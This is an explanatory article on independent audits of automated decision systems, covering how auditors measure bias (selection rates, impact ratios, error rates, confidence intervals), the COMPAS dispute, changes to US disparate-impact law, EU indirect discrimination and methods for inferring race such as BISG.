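# Independent audits of AI systems and the public disclosure of bias measures

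## What an algorithmic audit is and who carries it out

An algorithmic audit is a systematic examination of an automated system against stated criteria, ending in a report. The systems range from simple statistical scores to large AI models. Auditors examine them because their output affects people's lives, including who gets a job interview or a mortgage and how likely a court thinks a defendant is to reoffend.

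Auditing is older than the current AI industry. From the 1960s, American social scientists ran audit studies to see whether employers and lenders obeyed the new civil rights laws. Later, competitors of American Airlines noticed that their flights kept dropping out of the search results in SABRE, the booking system American operated for travel agents. They compiled data on the pattern, and in 1983 the US Civil Aeronautics Board began an investigation. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist who describes the case in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), counts it among the earliest known AI audits.

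Researchers and officials still disagree about what counts as an algorithmic audit. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found that people use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, uses "audit" for any assessment of an algorithmic system. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) counts an assessment as an audit only if the assessor is separate from the team that built the system and the purpose is to hold someone to account.

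### The four parts of an audit

Despite their disagreements, most of these writers take an audit to involve a system, a criterion, some evidence and a report. Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and an employer invites everyone who scores 70 or more to interview.

The system is whatever the auditor has undertaken to examine, and the audit needs to define it precisely. An auditor could pass a tool as the vendor ships it but fail the same tool as the employer uses it, with a cut-off at 70. Birhane and colleagues exclude studies of hypothetical models that researchers train for the purpose, but they accept a stand-in when auditors can't access the real product. For instance, one group that wanted to audit the exam-monitoring product Proctorio tested the open-source software it is built on.

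The criterion is the standard the auditor holds the system to. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) sorts criteria into technical, legal and ethical ones. For the hiring tool, a technical criterion might be how well the scores predict job performance. A legal one might be a limit on the gap between men's and women's success rates. The choice matters because the same tool can do well on one and badly on the other. The DRCF argues that where the field has no agreed standards, an auditor can offer advice but not assurance.

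Evidence comes at three depths in the regulators' scheme:

- In a governance audit, the auditor reads policies and records: did the employer decide who may overrule the score, and does anyone ever do it?
- In an empirical audit, the auditor compares what goes into the tool with what comes out.
- In a technical audit, the auditor inspects the code, the training data and the way the developers built the model.

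An empirical audit can show that women score lower, but it does not usually explain why. The regulators therefore suggest it as a first step before a technical audit, which is slower and more expensive.

The report of the findings goes to the audited organisation, a regulator, a court or the public, and who receives it greatly affects what happens next.

### Benchmarks, impact assessments, certificates and monitoring

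A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases used to produce a score. The vendor might run its tool on 10,000 old applications and report that it picked out the eventual good hires 80% of the time. An auditor could use that number as evidence, and *Audit Cards* (2025) treats benchmarks this way, as one possible method within an evaluation. Someone still has to decide whether those 10,000 applications resemble this employer's applicants, and whether 80% is good enough.

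An impact assessment starts from a more open question. Before switching the tool on, the employer would ask who it might harm and how. Those people might include applicants with a gap in their employment because of illness, or people whose first language is not English. Bogen puts such inquiries on a scale from "exploratory", where nobody has fixed the list of harms in advance, to "specific", where the assessor applies a defined measure to a defined harm. A typical bias audit is at the specific end, so it gives a firmer answer but misses whatever nobody thought to measure. The timing can also differ, although not reliably. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes risk assessments, which come before launch, from impact evaluations, which come after.

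With a certificate, an approved body vouches that a system or process meets a standard. The body normally relies on an audit to reach its verdict, but the customer sees only the verdict. Certification therefore needs a settled standard and a way to approve certifiers. Britain had neither in full when its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed the market for AI assurance, the department's term for measuring and vouching for AI systems. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in Britain. A certificate also covers only particular uses. If the hiring tool were certified for ranking sales staff, that would be little evidence of how it ranks nurses.

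Continuous monitoring measures the system repeatedly while it runs. An audit usually measures it at one point in time, so the findings go out of date as the software changes. The DRCF notes that some developers retrain their models every week or even every day, and earlier measurements may no longer hold after retraining. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, says an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that auditors combine periodic deep reviews with automated checks in between. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) instead counts monitoring as a form of audit, classing it as "ex post", or after deployment. Under either definition, a January audit that found no problems with the hiring tool is weak evidence about the model after the vendor retrains it in March.

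### First, second and third parties

In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own system. In a second-party audit, a customer or supplier examines it, as when an employer tests a hiring tool before renewing its contract with the vendor. In a third-party audit, the examiner belongs to neither the organisation nor any of its customers or suppliers, though the organisation may still pay for the audit. An outsider audit is a third-party audit that the organisation neither commissioned nor agreed to.

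Much of the literature defines these categories differently. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini call hired contractors second parties and use "third party" only for people with no contract. Birhane and colleagues call anyone with a contract an internal auditor, including the "independent auditors" whom large online platforms must hire under the EU's Digital Services Act. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), however, uses "third-party" for commercial firms that sell their services to the companies they examine.

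Disagreement over what counts as a third-party audit has caused at least one public dispute. The company pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, paid the researchers Wilson and Mislove and their colleagues to audit its product, and marketed the result as a "third-party audit". Members of the academic community where the study appeared objected in an open letter that the company had funded the work and that several of its employees were co-authors. A hired auditor is a third party under the British government's definition and a second party under Costanza-Chock's, but co-authorship by the company's own employees is hard to reconcile with either. Anyone who sees the phrase on a vendor's website would do well to ask who paid for the audit, who wrote the report and who could have stopped its publication.

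### Regulators, hired experts and outsiders

Independent auditors come in three kinds, and what separates them in practice is how they get their evidence.

Regulators can compel companies to give access to their systems. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can demand data and code from a business under competition and consumer law, and can compel individuals to attend interviews. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can run tests on a company's premises. The Financial Conduct Authority can commission a report from an outside "skilled person" with expertise it lacks. Australia's competition regulator used this kind of access to inspect the ranking algorithm of the hotel site Trivago. It found that the algorithm favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions, which a traveller would have struggled to prove from search results alone.

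Regulators lack capacity. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments have trouble hiring and keeping specialists and keeping up with the technology. Their argument concerns frontier models and applies less to a tool that scores job applications, which is much simpler to examine, but there are a great many such tools. According to the DRCF, a regulator that leaves some auditing to private firms gives up some control but can cover more systems than its own staff could.

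Hired experts get their access by contract. Wilson and Mislove's team examined pymetrics' code and tested its performance on deliberately biased data, which no outsider could have done. When the consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, another vendor of candidate screening, it reviewed documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. But the contract also sets limits. HireVue drew criticism for misrepresenting ORCAA's results and for releasing the report only to people who accepted a non-disclosure agreement. Clients also withhold information from their auditors. The UK government attributes this to commercial confidentiality, other priorities and a fear of sharing too much when nobody has established what an auditor needs.

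Civil society groups, journalists and academics choose their own targets, so they can examine systems whose owners would never commission an audit. In the best-known case, the news organisation ProPublica studied a score that American courts used to predict reoffending. Its reporters compared the predictions with what defendants did over the next two years, and found that the score falsely flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal set up 100 automated accounts to learn what TikTok would recommend to them. Outsiders could test the hiring tool by sending in pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex. They would see who got an invitation, but not the scores, the cut-off or the code. Metaxa contrasts this with financial auditing, where the company under audit has to hand over its records.

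### How many auditors there are

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini made the first broad attempt to count algorithmic auditors. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations who worked on algorithmic audits or on something directly relevant, and 152 people answered their survey. Only 56 respondents (37%) had ever taken part in an audit. The rest were mostly researchers and advocates, so the 438 were people interested in audits more than professional auditors. Respondents were also concentrated in the United States, which accounted for 90 responses, while Africa, Asia and South America had one auditor each.

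The survey also found that only 7% of auditors used a standardised framework and tools in 2022. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, and four supplied actual results. Among contractors, 58% lacked access they needed to data or technical parts of the system, compared with 50% of auditors without a contract and none of the in-house auditors. The gap between the first two groups is smaller than one would expect, but the survey reached only 16 contractors and 11 auditors without a contract, so the comparison is not very reliable.

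A later count covers only Britain, where DSIT estimated in November 2024 that 524 firms, with some 12,500 employees, supplied AI assurance. Of these firms, 84 specialised in it, up from 17 in a government study the year before. The total includes 225 AI developers, as well as firms that sell training and advice, but leaves out the non-profits and universities that do most of the outsider auditing, so it is not directly comparable with the 189 organisations of 2022. Nothing better seems to have replaced the DSIT estimate. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which criticises the industry for growing up almost entirely in rich countries, still relied on it in July 2026.

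### What happens after the report

Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that an audit produces information but does not guarantee accountability, because other people have to understand the findings and use them. In the 2022 survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the audited organisation never made, and 65% said they could get no commitment to fix problems within a set time. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies alongside the work of journalists, law firms, consultancies and government bodies, and found that only some audits led to the outcomes the auditors wanted.

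The audits that led to change had the backing of someone with the power to act. SABRE's rivals could document the missing flights, but it took the Civil Aeronautics Board to ban what it called "display bias". Foxglove, a British non-profit law firm, went to court over the Home Office's algorithm for sorting visa applications, and the Home Office stopped using it. Sometimes the organisation itself acts. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The press reported this in 2018, but if Amazon had kept the tool, it is not clear who else would have known about the discrimination.

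### Protected attributes and aggregate figures

Auditors who look for bias usually start with protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The list varies by country, and auditors do not check all of it. Age, race or ethnicity, and sex were the only attributes that more than half of the auditors in the 2022 survey said they considered. Alex Vaughan, then chief science officer of pymetrics, told the researchers that clients had no legal duty to test for very small groups, and that small samples also made such tests difficult.

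To make the comparison, the auditor starts from individual records. One row of the employer's data might describe a 52-year-old woman who scored 64 and was not invited to an interview. The published report normally contains aggregate figures instead. If the employer invited 300 of 600 male applicants and 140 of 400 female applicants, the report would give success rates of 50% and 35%, or an impact ratio, which is one rate divided by the other. The woman's row cannot show that the tool favours men, since many men also scored 64. The success rates show a gap between the groups, but she cannot use them to work out whether she should have been interviewed.

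## The measures of bias that audits report

The success rates and the impact ratio in the hiring example are two of the figures an auditor could compute from the employer's records. About half a dozen are in common use, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another.

### Who gets selected

The selection rate is the share of a group that the system accepts or advances:

selection rate = people advanced ÷ people assessed

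Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, who studied New York City's mandatory bias audits in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), illustrate it with a job for which 100 men and 100 women apply. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. An auditor can compare the two rates by dividing or by subtracting:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

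statistical parity gap = one group's selection rate − the other's = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points

The ratio and the gap can give very different impressions. If the tool advanced only 5 of the men and 4 of the women, the impact ratio would still be 0.8, but the gap would shrink to one percentage point. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. If a tool passes 98% of men and 96% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.98, close to parity, but women are rejected twice as often as men.

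Some tools only produce a score and leave the decision to the employer. For these, New York's law uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the sample's median. This rate can miss a disparity at the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose the median score is 50 and the employer invites people who score 70 or more. If men and women score above 50 equally often but far fewer women than men reach 70, the audit would still report an impact ratio of 1.

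### Who gets selected wrongly

Selection rates take no account of whether the decisions were right. To measure that, an auditor needs to know the true outcome for each person, such as whether an applicant could do the job. Suppose that 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women could, and that the tool sorted them like this:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Able, advanced | 40 | 30 |
| Able, rejected | 10 | 20 |
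| Unable, advanced | 10 | 10 |
| Unable, rejected | 40 | 40 |

The selection rates are still 50% and 40%, but the auditor can now compute several more figures:

- The true positive rate is the share of able people whom the tool advances: 40 ÷ 50 = 80% for men and 30 ÷ 50 = 60% for women. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2023), in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, define the equal opportunity gap as the difference between these rates, here 20 percentage points.
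- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of able people whom the tool rejects: 20% for men and 40% for women.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unable people whom the tool advances: 10 ÷ 50 = 20% for both sexes.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of advanced people who are able: 40 ÷ 50 = 80% for men and 30 ÷ 40 = 75% for women.

A vendor could truthfully advertise equal false positive rates for this tool, even though it rejects capable women twice as often as capable men. The error that deserves attention depends on the use. In hiring, a false negative denies a capable applicant a job. When a court uses a score to predict reoffending, a "positive" is a prediction of crime, so a false positive may keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended.

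These measures are harder to obtain than selection rates, at least in hiring. An employer can estimate the predictive value from its staff records, but it has to guess at the false negative rate because it rarely learns how well the people it rejected would have performed.

### The four-fifths rule and sampling error

In 1978 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio for the women in the example is exactly 0.8, and it would have fallen below the threshold if the tool had advanced only 39 of them.

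The rule has shaped how auditors report bias in hiring, but it has never been the legal test for discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues note that the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb". The guidelines also let agencies disregard a large difference if it is based on small numbers, and act on a smaller one if it is statistically and practically significant.

Small numbers are a serious problem for the impact ratio. An auditor sees one batch of applicants, and another batch would have given a somewhat different result even if the tool stayed the same. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true ratio in 95% of repeated samples. For ratios, statisticians work on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error in this example is

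√(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) ≈ 0.158

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. On the ordinary scale, that means dividing and multiplying 0.8 by about 1.36, which gives a range from roughly 0.59 to 1.09. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a tool that severely disadvantages women to one that slightly favours them.

With 10,000 men and 10,000 women and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to roughly 0.78 to 0.83. The auditor can then be confident that the tool advances women less often than men, but still can't say whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8.

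Chance can also make a fair tool look biased. If a tool advances 45% of men and 45% of women in the long run, one sex will have an impact ratio below 0.8 in about one in seven samples of 100 men and 100 women. For very small groups, the ratio is close to meaningless. If the most selected group has a selection rate of 50% and another group has only five applicants, the smaller group's ratio is 0.8 when two of them are selected and 0.4 when one is. A confidence interval accounts only for this chance variation, not for any distortion from applicants whose sex or race the auditor doesn't know.

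### What pooling hides

Auditors can get bigger samples by combining the records of several employers who use the same tool. But the combined figure may describe none of them:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.6 (women) |
| Employer B | 60 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.6 (men) |
| Both together | 160 of 400 | 160 of 400 | 1.0 |

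Each employer's impact ratio is well below four-fifths, but the pooled audit shows perfect parity. A woman applying to Employer A would learn nothing useful from the pooled audit. Gerchick and colleagues list opaque aggregation of data among the main weaknesses of New York's audits.

Pooling can also create a disparity. In 1973 the graduate school of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. When the statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues looked department by department, they found no general pattern of bias against women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes.

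The same thing happens when an auditor pools different kinds of people within a group. Hamman and colleagues describe a system that shows an advertisement for expensive housing to rich white people and poor Black people, but not to poor white people or rich Black people. If the four groups are the same size, Black and white people see the advertisement equally often and the statistical parity gap is zero, even though the system doesn't show it to the Black people who could afford the housing.

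Breaking the figures down avoids these errors but leaves smaller samples and wider intervals. An auditor with enough data should report both the pooled and the separate figures, with the number of people each is based on.

### Why a tool cannot satisfy every measure

Some of these measures conflict mathematically when groups have different base rates, so more data does not remove every disagreement between them. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that actually has the outcome the tool is meant to predict.

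In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the tool correctly picks out pN × (1 − FNR) of them. These correct picks make up a share PPV of all its picks, so the number of wrong picks must be pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't have the outcome gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017. It means that if two groups have different base rates, and the tool has the same predictive value and false negative rate for both, then the false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are a tool whose picks are always right and one that never picks out anyone who has the outcome.

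A tool might screen two groups of 1,000 applicants with a predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each. In the first group, 500 applicants can do the job. The tool advances 400 of them and 100 of the 500 who cannot, so its false positive rate is 20%. In the second group, 300 can do the job. The tool advances 240 of them and 60 of the other 700, so its false positive rate is about 8.6%. It advances 500 people from the first group and 300 from the second, so the impact ratio is 0.6 and the tool also breaks the four-fifths rule.

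The developer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 20% by advancing 80 more people who can't do the job. But then only 63% of the people advanced from that group would be able to do the job, compared with 80% from the first, and an employer who noticed would have a reason to distrust applicants from the second group.

### The COMPAS dispute

The argument over COMPAS, a score that predicts the risk of reoffending, arose from this conflict. ProPublica investigated the score in 2016. It and Northpointe, which sold the score, drew opposite conclusions from the same records from Broward County, Florida.

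ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not charged with a new crime over the following two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had wrongly rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants as low risk. Both kinds of error disadvantaged Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that a judge needs to know how likely a defendant with a given rating is to reoffend. By that measure, COMPAS treated the groups about equally, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants it rated medium or high risk reoffended. The company considered this the proper test of fairness and said that ProPublica's error rates mostly reflected the groups' different base rates of reoffending, about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

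The formula supports Northpointe on the arithmetic. If COMPAS's predictive value and false negative rate had been the same for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rates would still have been about 27% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica found would have remained.

That doesn't make the gap harmless, because more Black defendants who would have stayed out of trouble were still labelled high-risk. The base rates are also rates of criminal charges. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, Black people who commit an offence are more likely to be charged, and the recorded difference in reoffending will exceed the real one. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar conflict in 2016 for tools that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions, so a more finely graded score would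 not have avoided it. Somebody has to decide which errors matter most, and an auditor who reports a single measure makes that decision for the reader.

### From a disparity to unfair discrimination

Suppose an audit does find that a hiring tool gives women an impact ratio of 0.7. The conclusion that the employer discriminates unfairly needs four premises:

1. The tool really does advance women at a lower rate than men.
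2. The tool causes the difference.
3. The disadvantage is unnecessary, because the tool's criterion has little to do with the job or because another method would work as well and reject fewer women.
4. Putting a group at an unnecessary disadvantage is unfair discrimination, even if nobody intended it.

The impact ratio is direct evidence only that a group has a lower rate. Several of the objections to the other premises appear in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law.

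Whether women really do worse is a statistical question. A sceptic can object that the sample was too small or that the auditor pooled employers who have little in common. An auditor with enough records can answer both objections by publishing confidence intervals and separate figures for each employer.

Causation is harder to establish. In *Wards Cove* (1989) the Supreme Court considered an Alaskan salmon cannery where most of the cannery workers were non-white and most of the other staff were white. The Court held that those statistics alone were not enough, because the workers had to identify the specific hiring practice responsible. An audit of a hiring tool at least compares people who applied for the same job and were assessed by the same tool, but a disparity between men and women could still arise because the women who applied had less experience. Auditors can also send in paired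 applications, but these will not detect a tool that penalises gaps in employment, since both applications in a pair would contain the same gap. To find out whether that penalty causes the disparity, the auditor has to rerun the tool without the penalty.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that, when judging necessity, courts should presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are related to the job. It also argues that an alternative should count only if it is equally effective, taking its cost into account. *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) is a counterexample to the presumption. The employer required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to performance in the jobs, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. A presumption in the employer's favour would make such requirements harder to challenge.

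Alternatives may be easier to find for software than they were for Duke Power, since a vendor can train several versions of a model and compare them. Hamman and colleagues note that developers can largely prevent disparate impact by including a fairness measure in what the model optimises. But this normally means using people's race or sex during training, which critics may also call discrimination.

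The deepest disagreement is over intent. Opponents say that discrimination means treating a person worse because of race or sex, and that a neutral test applied to everyone does not do this. They add that liability for unequal results pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. Their main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others, and the Supreme Court held that this was itself illegal discrimination.

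Defenders reply that a pointless barrier harms the person it excludes just as much, whatever the employer intended. They can also say that an employer whose test is related to the job has a defence, and so does not need a quota. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that nearly every hiring practice affects some group unequally, and that proving necessity under the current guidelines is so expensive that employers are tempted to use racial balancing. That claim is partly empirical, and the opinion supports it more with court cases and legal scholarship than with evidence of how often employers use racial balancing.

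A rule based only on intent is also a poor fit for automated tools. A developer can build a model without ever looking at race or sex, and the model may still rely on proxies, other facts about a person that correlate with those attributes. The resulting disparity would be unintentional, and it might go undiscovered unless someone measured outcomes by group. This seems a good reason to keep measuring disparities, even for someone who thinks a disparity alone should never make an employer liable.

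### Disparate impact in American law

American lawyers call intentional discrimination "disparate treatment" and unjustified unequal effects "disparate impact". In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991. In a Title VII case, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court also accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but warned that liability based on a statistical disparity alone would raise serious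 constitutional questions.

The federal government has been abandoning the doctrine since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order directs agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules, guidance and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The main changes outside employment so far are these:

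- In December 2025 the Justice Department published a rule removing disparate impact from parts of its regulations under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programmes.
- In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) dropped it from the rules on equal access to credit, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The bureau reasoned that the credit statute contains no language about effects. It will still treat the deliberate use of a proxy for race or sex as intentional discrimination, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*.
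- In July 2026 the Education Department stopped treating school policies with unequal effects as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect make companies take race into account. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* called it the latest of several agencies to do so.

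In employment, the EEOC has stopped investigating complaints based on disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic commissioner, denounced the enforcement plan reflecting this policy and pointed to the growing use of AI tools with "inherent biases". On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional. Under the office's reading of Title VII, a disparity matters only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination, and an employer only has to show that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The office also requires proof of an equally effective alternative for any liability, whereas under the three-step test a plaintiff needs one only after the employer has justified the practice.

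SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EEOC went further in December 2026 and approved a final rule rescinding the Uniform Guidelines. This removes the official source of the four-fifths rule. On December 8 the commission also voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. In NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that companies had misused the data to favour some groups, and that investigators can still subpoena it. Kotagal replied that erasing the data would make discrimination harder to prove. The vote may also cause practical problems in New York, whose audit law takes its list of racial and sex categories from that federal report.

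The statute remains in force. The opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), and it lacks the force of law, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The credit rule still leaves mortgage lenders open to disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) names New Jersey as one of the states that still recognise disparate impact. A rejected applicant can therefore still use an impact ratio of 0.7 as evidence in court, but is unlikely to get help from a federal agency.

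The Supreme Court may soon change the legal position again. On October 19, 2026, it agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, a challenge to a Maryland county's race-neutral admissions policies, according to the civil rights research group PRRAC (2026). The case concerns schools, but it raises the question of what disparate impact evidence can prove. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could affect employment law too.

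### Indirect discrimination in EU law

The European Union's equivalent is indirect discrimination, and its legal standing is much more secure. EU directives on race, on sex, and on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work define it in nearly the same way. An apparently neutral rule or practice is unlawful if it puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. The claimant doesn't have to prove intent, and once they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. "Appropriate and necessary" is a stricter standard than the rational business purpose that the US Justice Department now proposes.

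EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so courts judge whether a disparity is large enough to suggest discrimination. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999) the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, an impact ratio of 0.89. The Court thought that this did not, on its face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women than men qualified. It added that a smaller disparity could still be evidence of indirect discrimination if it persisted over a long period. An auditor can establish that persistence only by measuring the same system repeatedly.

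## How auditors find out who belongs to which group

Every bias measure compares groups, so an auditor needs group data, the records of who belongs to which group. Organisations often don't have them. LinkedIn has the self-reported race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, according to its researchers Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*.

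Sometimes data on group membership is missing because the law restricts it. American lenders have to record the race of mortgage applicants, but for other kinds of credit they generally may not ask. EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. These restrictions make deliberate discrimination harder, since a lender who doesn't know an applicant's race can't easily act on it. But they also leave the lender no direct way to check whether a model disadvantages a group through proxies.

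### Asking people

Self-report is usually the best source, but the people who answer may not resemble those who don't. In a LinkedIn analysis based only on the company's voluntary survey, 34.6% of white members and 33.4% of Black members held senior roles. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*, estimated these shares at 23.3% and 21.9% for a random sample of US members. The methods also differed, so the comparison is loose, but senior people were probably more likely to respond. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically, but the corrected estimates showed only the direction of bias correctly, not its size.

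Job applicants may also stay silent for fear that the employer will use the answer against them. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 833 European job seekers about sharing sensitive data for bias monitoring. In a direct ranking, respondents cared most about what information they would give and how it would be protected. When they chose between concrete scenarios, the purpose of the monitoring and the payment mattered more. They were also more willing to share when the scenario asked for more data, perhaps because they thought it would do more for fairness. The choices were hypothetical, and people applying for a real job may be more cautious.

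### Looking people up in official records

Some public records state people's race. North Carolina's voter file lists each voter's full name and self-reported race, so an auditor could match a list of local applicants against it. The match would miss anyone who isn't registered to vote, and most American states don't ask voters their race.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

When they have neither source, American auditors often estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from census figures on how many people with a given surname belong to each group, and uses Bayes' rule to adjust them for where the person lives:

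P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) ÷ the sum of that product over all groups

Suppose an applicant is called Harlow, and that 60% of Harlows are white, 35% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. The applicant's postal area is home to 1 in every 100,000 white Americans, 8 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 in every 100,000 other Americans. (All these figures are invented.)

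| Group | Share of Harlows | Residents per 100,000 of the group | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 17% |
| Black | 0.35 | 8 | 2.80 | 80% |
| Other | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 3% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 3.50 | 100% |

Judging by surname alone, the applicant is probably white, but adding the address raises the probability that they are Black to 80%. The auditor could label the applicant Black, which would be wrong for one in five such people, or count 0.8 of a person towards the Black selection rate and 0.17 towards the white one. LinkedIn uses this weighted method, partly because it doesn't want to assign a race to any member.

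The formula assumes that, within each group, surname and place are unrelated. Badrinarayanan and colleagues give the counterexample that Asian Americans called Kim are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown. The census data also have gaps, because the census often undercounts minorities and its surname files omit many of their rarer names, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

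### How inference distorts the measured gap

*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) recommends inferring people's groups to fill gaps while self-reports accumulate, but warns that this adds statistical bias to estimates of algorithmic bias. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), Xin, Hooker and Huang measured that distortion for 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They took each voter's self-reported race from the voter file and also inferred it from first name, surname and address. They then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for people of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code.

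Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters', based on self-reported race. Using inferred race overstated the gap by 29%, putting it at $3.42.

Two errors had opposite effects on the estimated gap. The inference labelled about a third of Black voters as white and a smaller share of white voters as Black. As a result, 11% of the people labelled white were Black and 22% of those labelled Black were white, which brought the two averages closer together. This mixing alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71.

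But the method also tends to assign people to the main group in their area, and premiums depend on the area too. It was likely to count Black voters in mostly white areas with cheap insurance as white, and white voters in mostly Black areas with expensive insurance as Black. This widened the inferred gap between Black and white voters by more than the mixing had narrowed it. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the inferred gaps were slightly too small.

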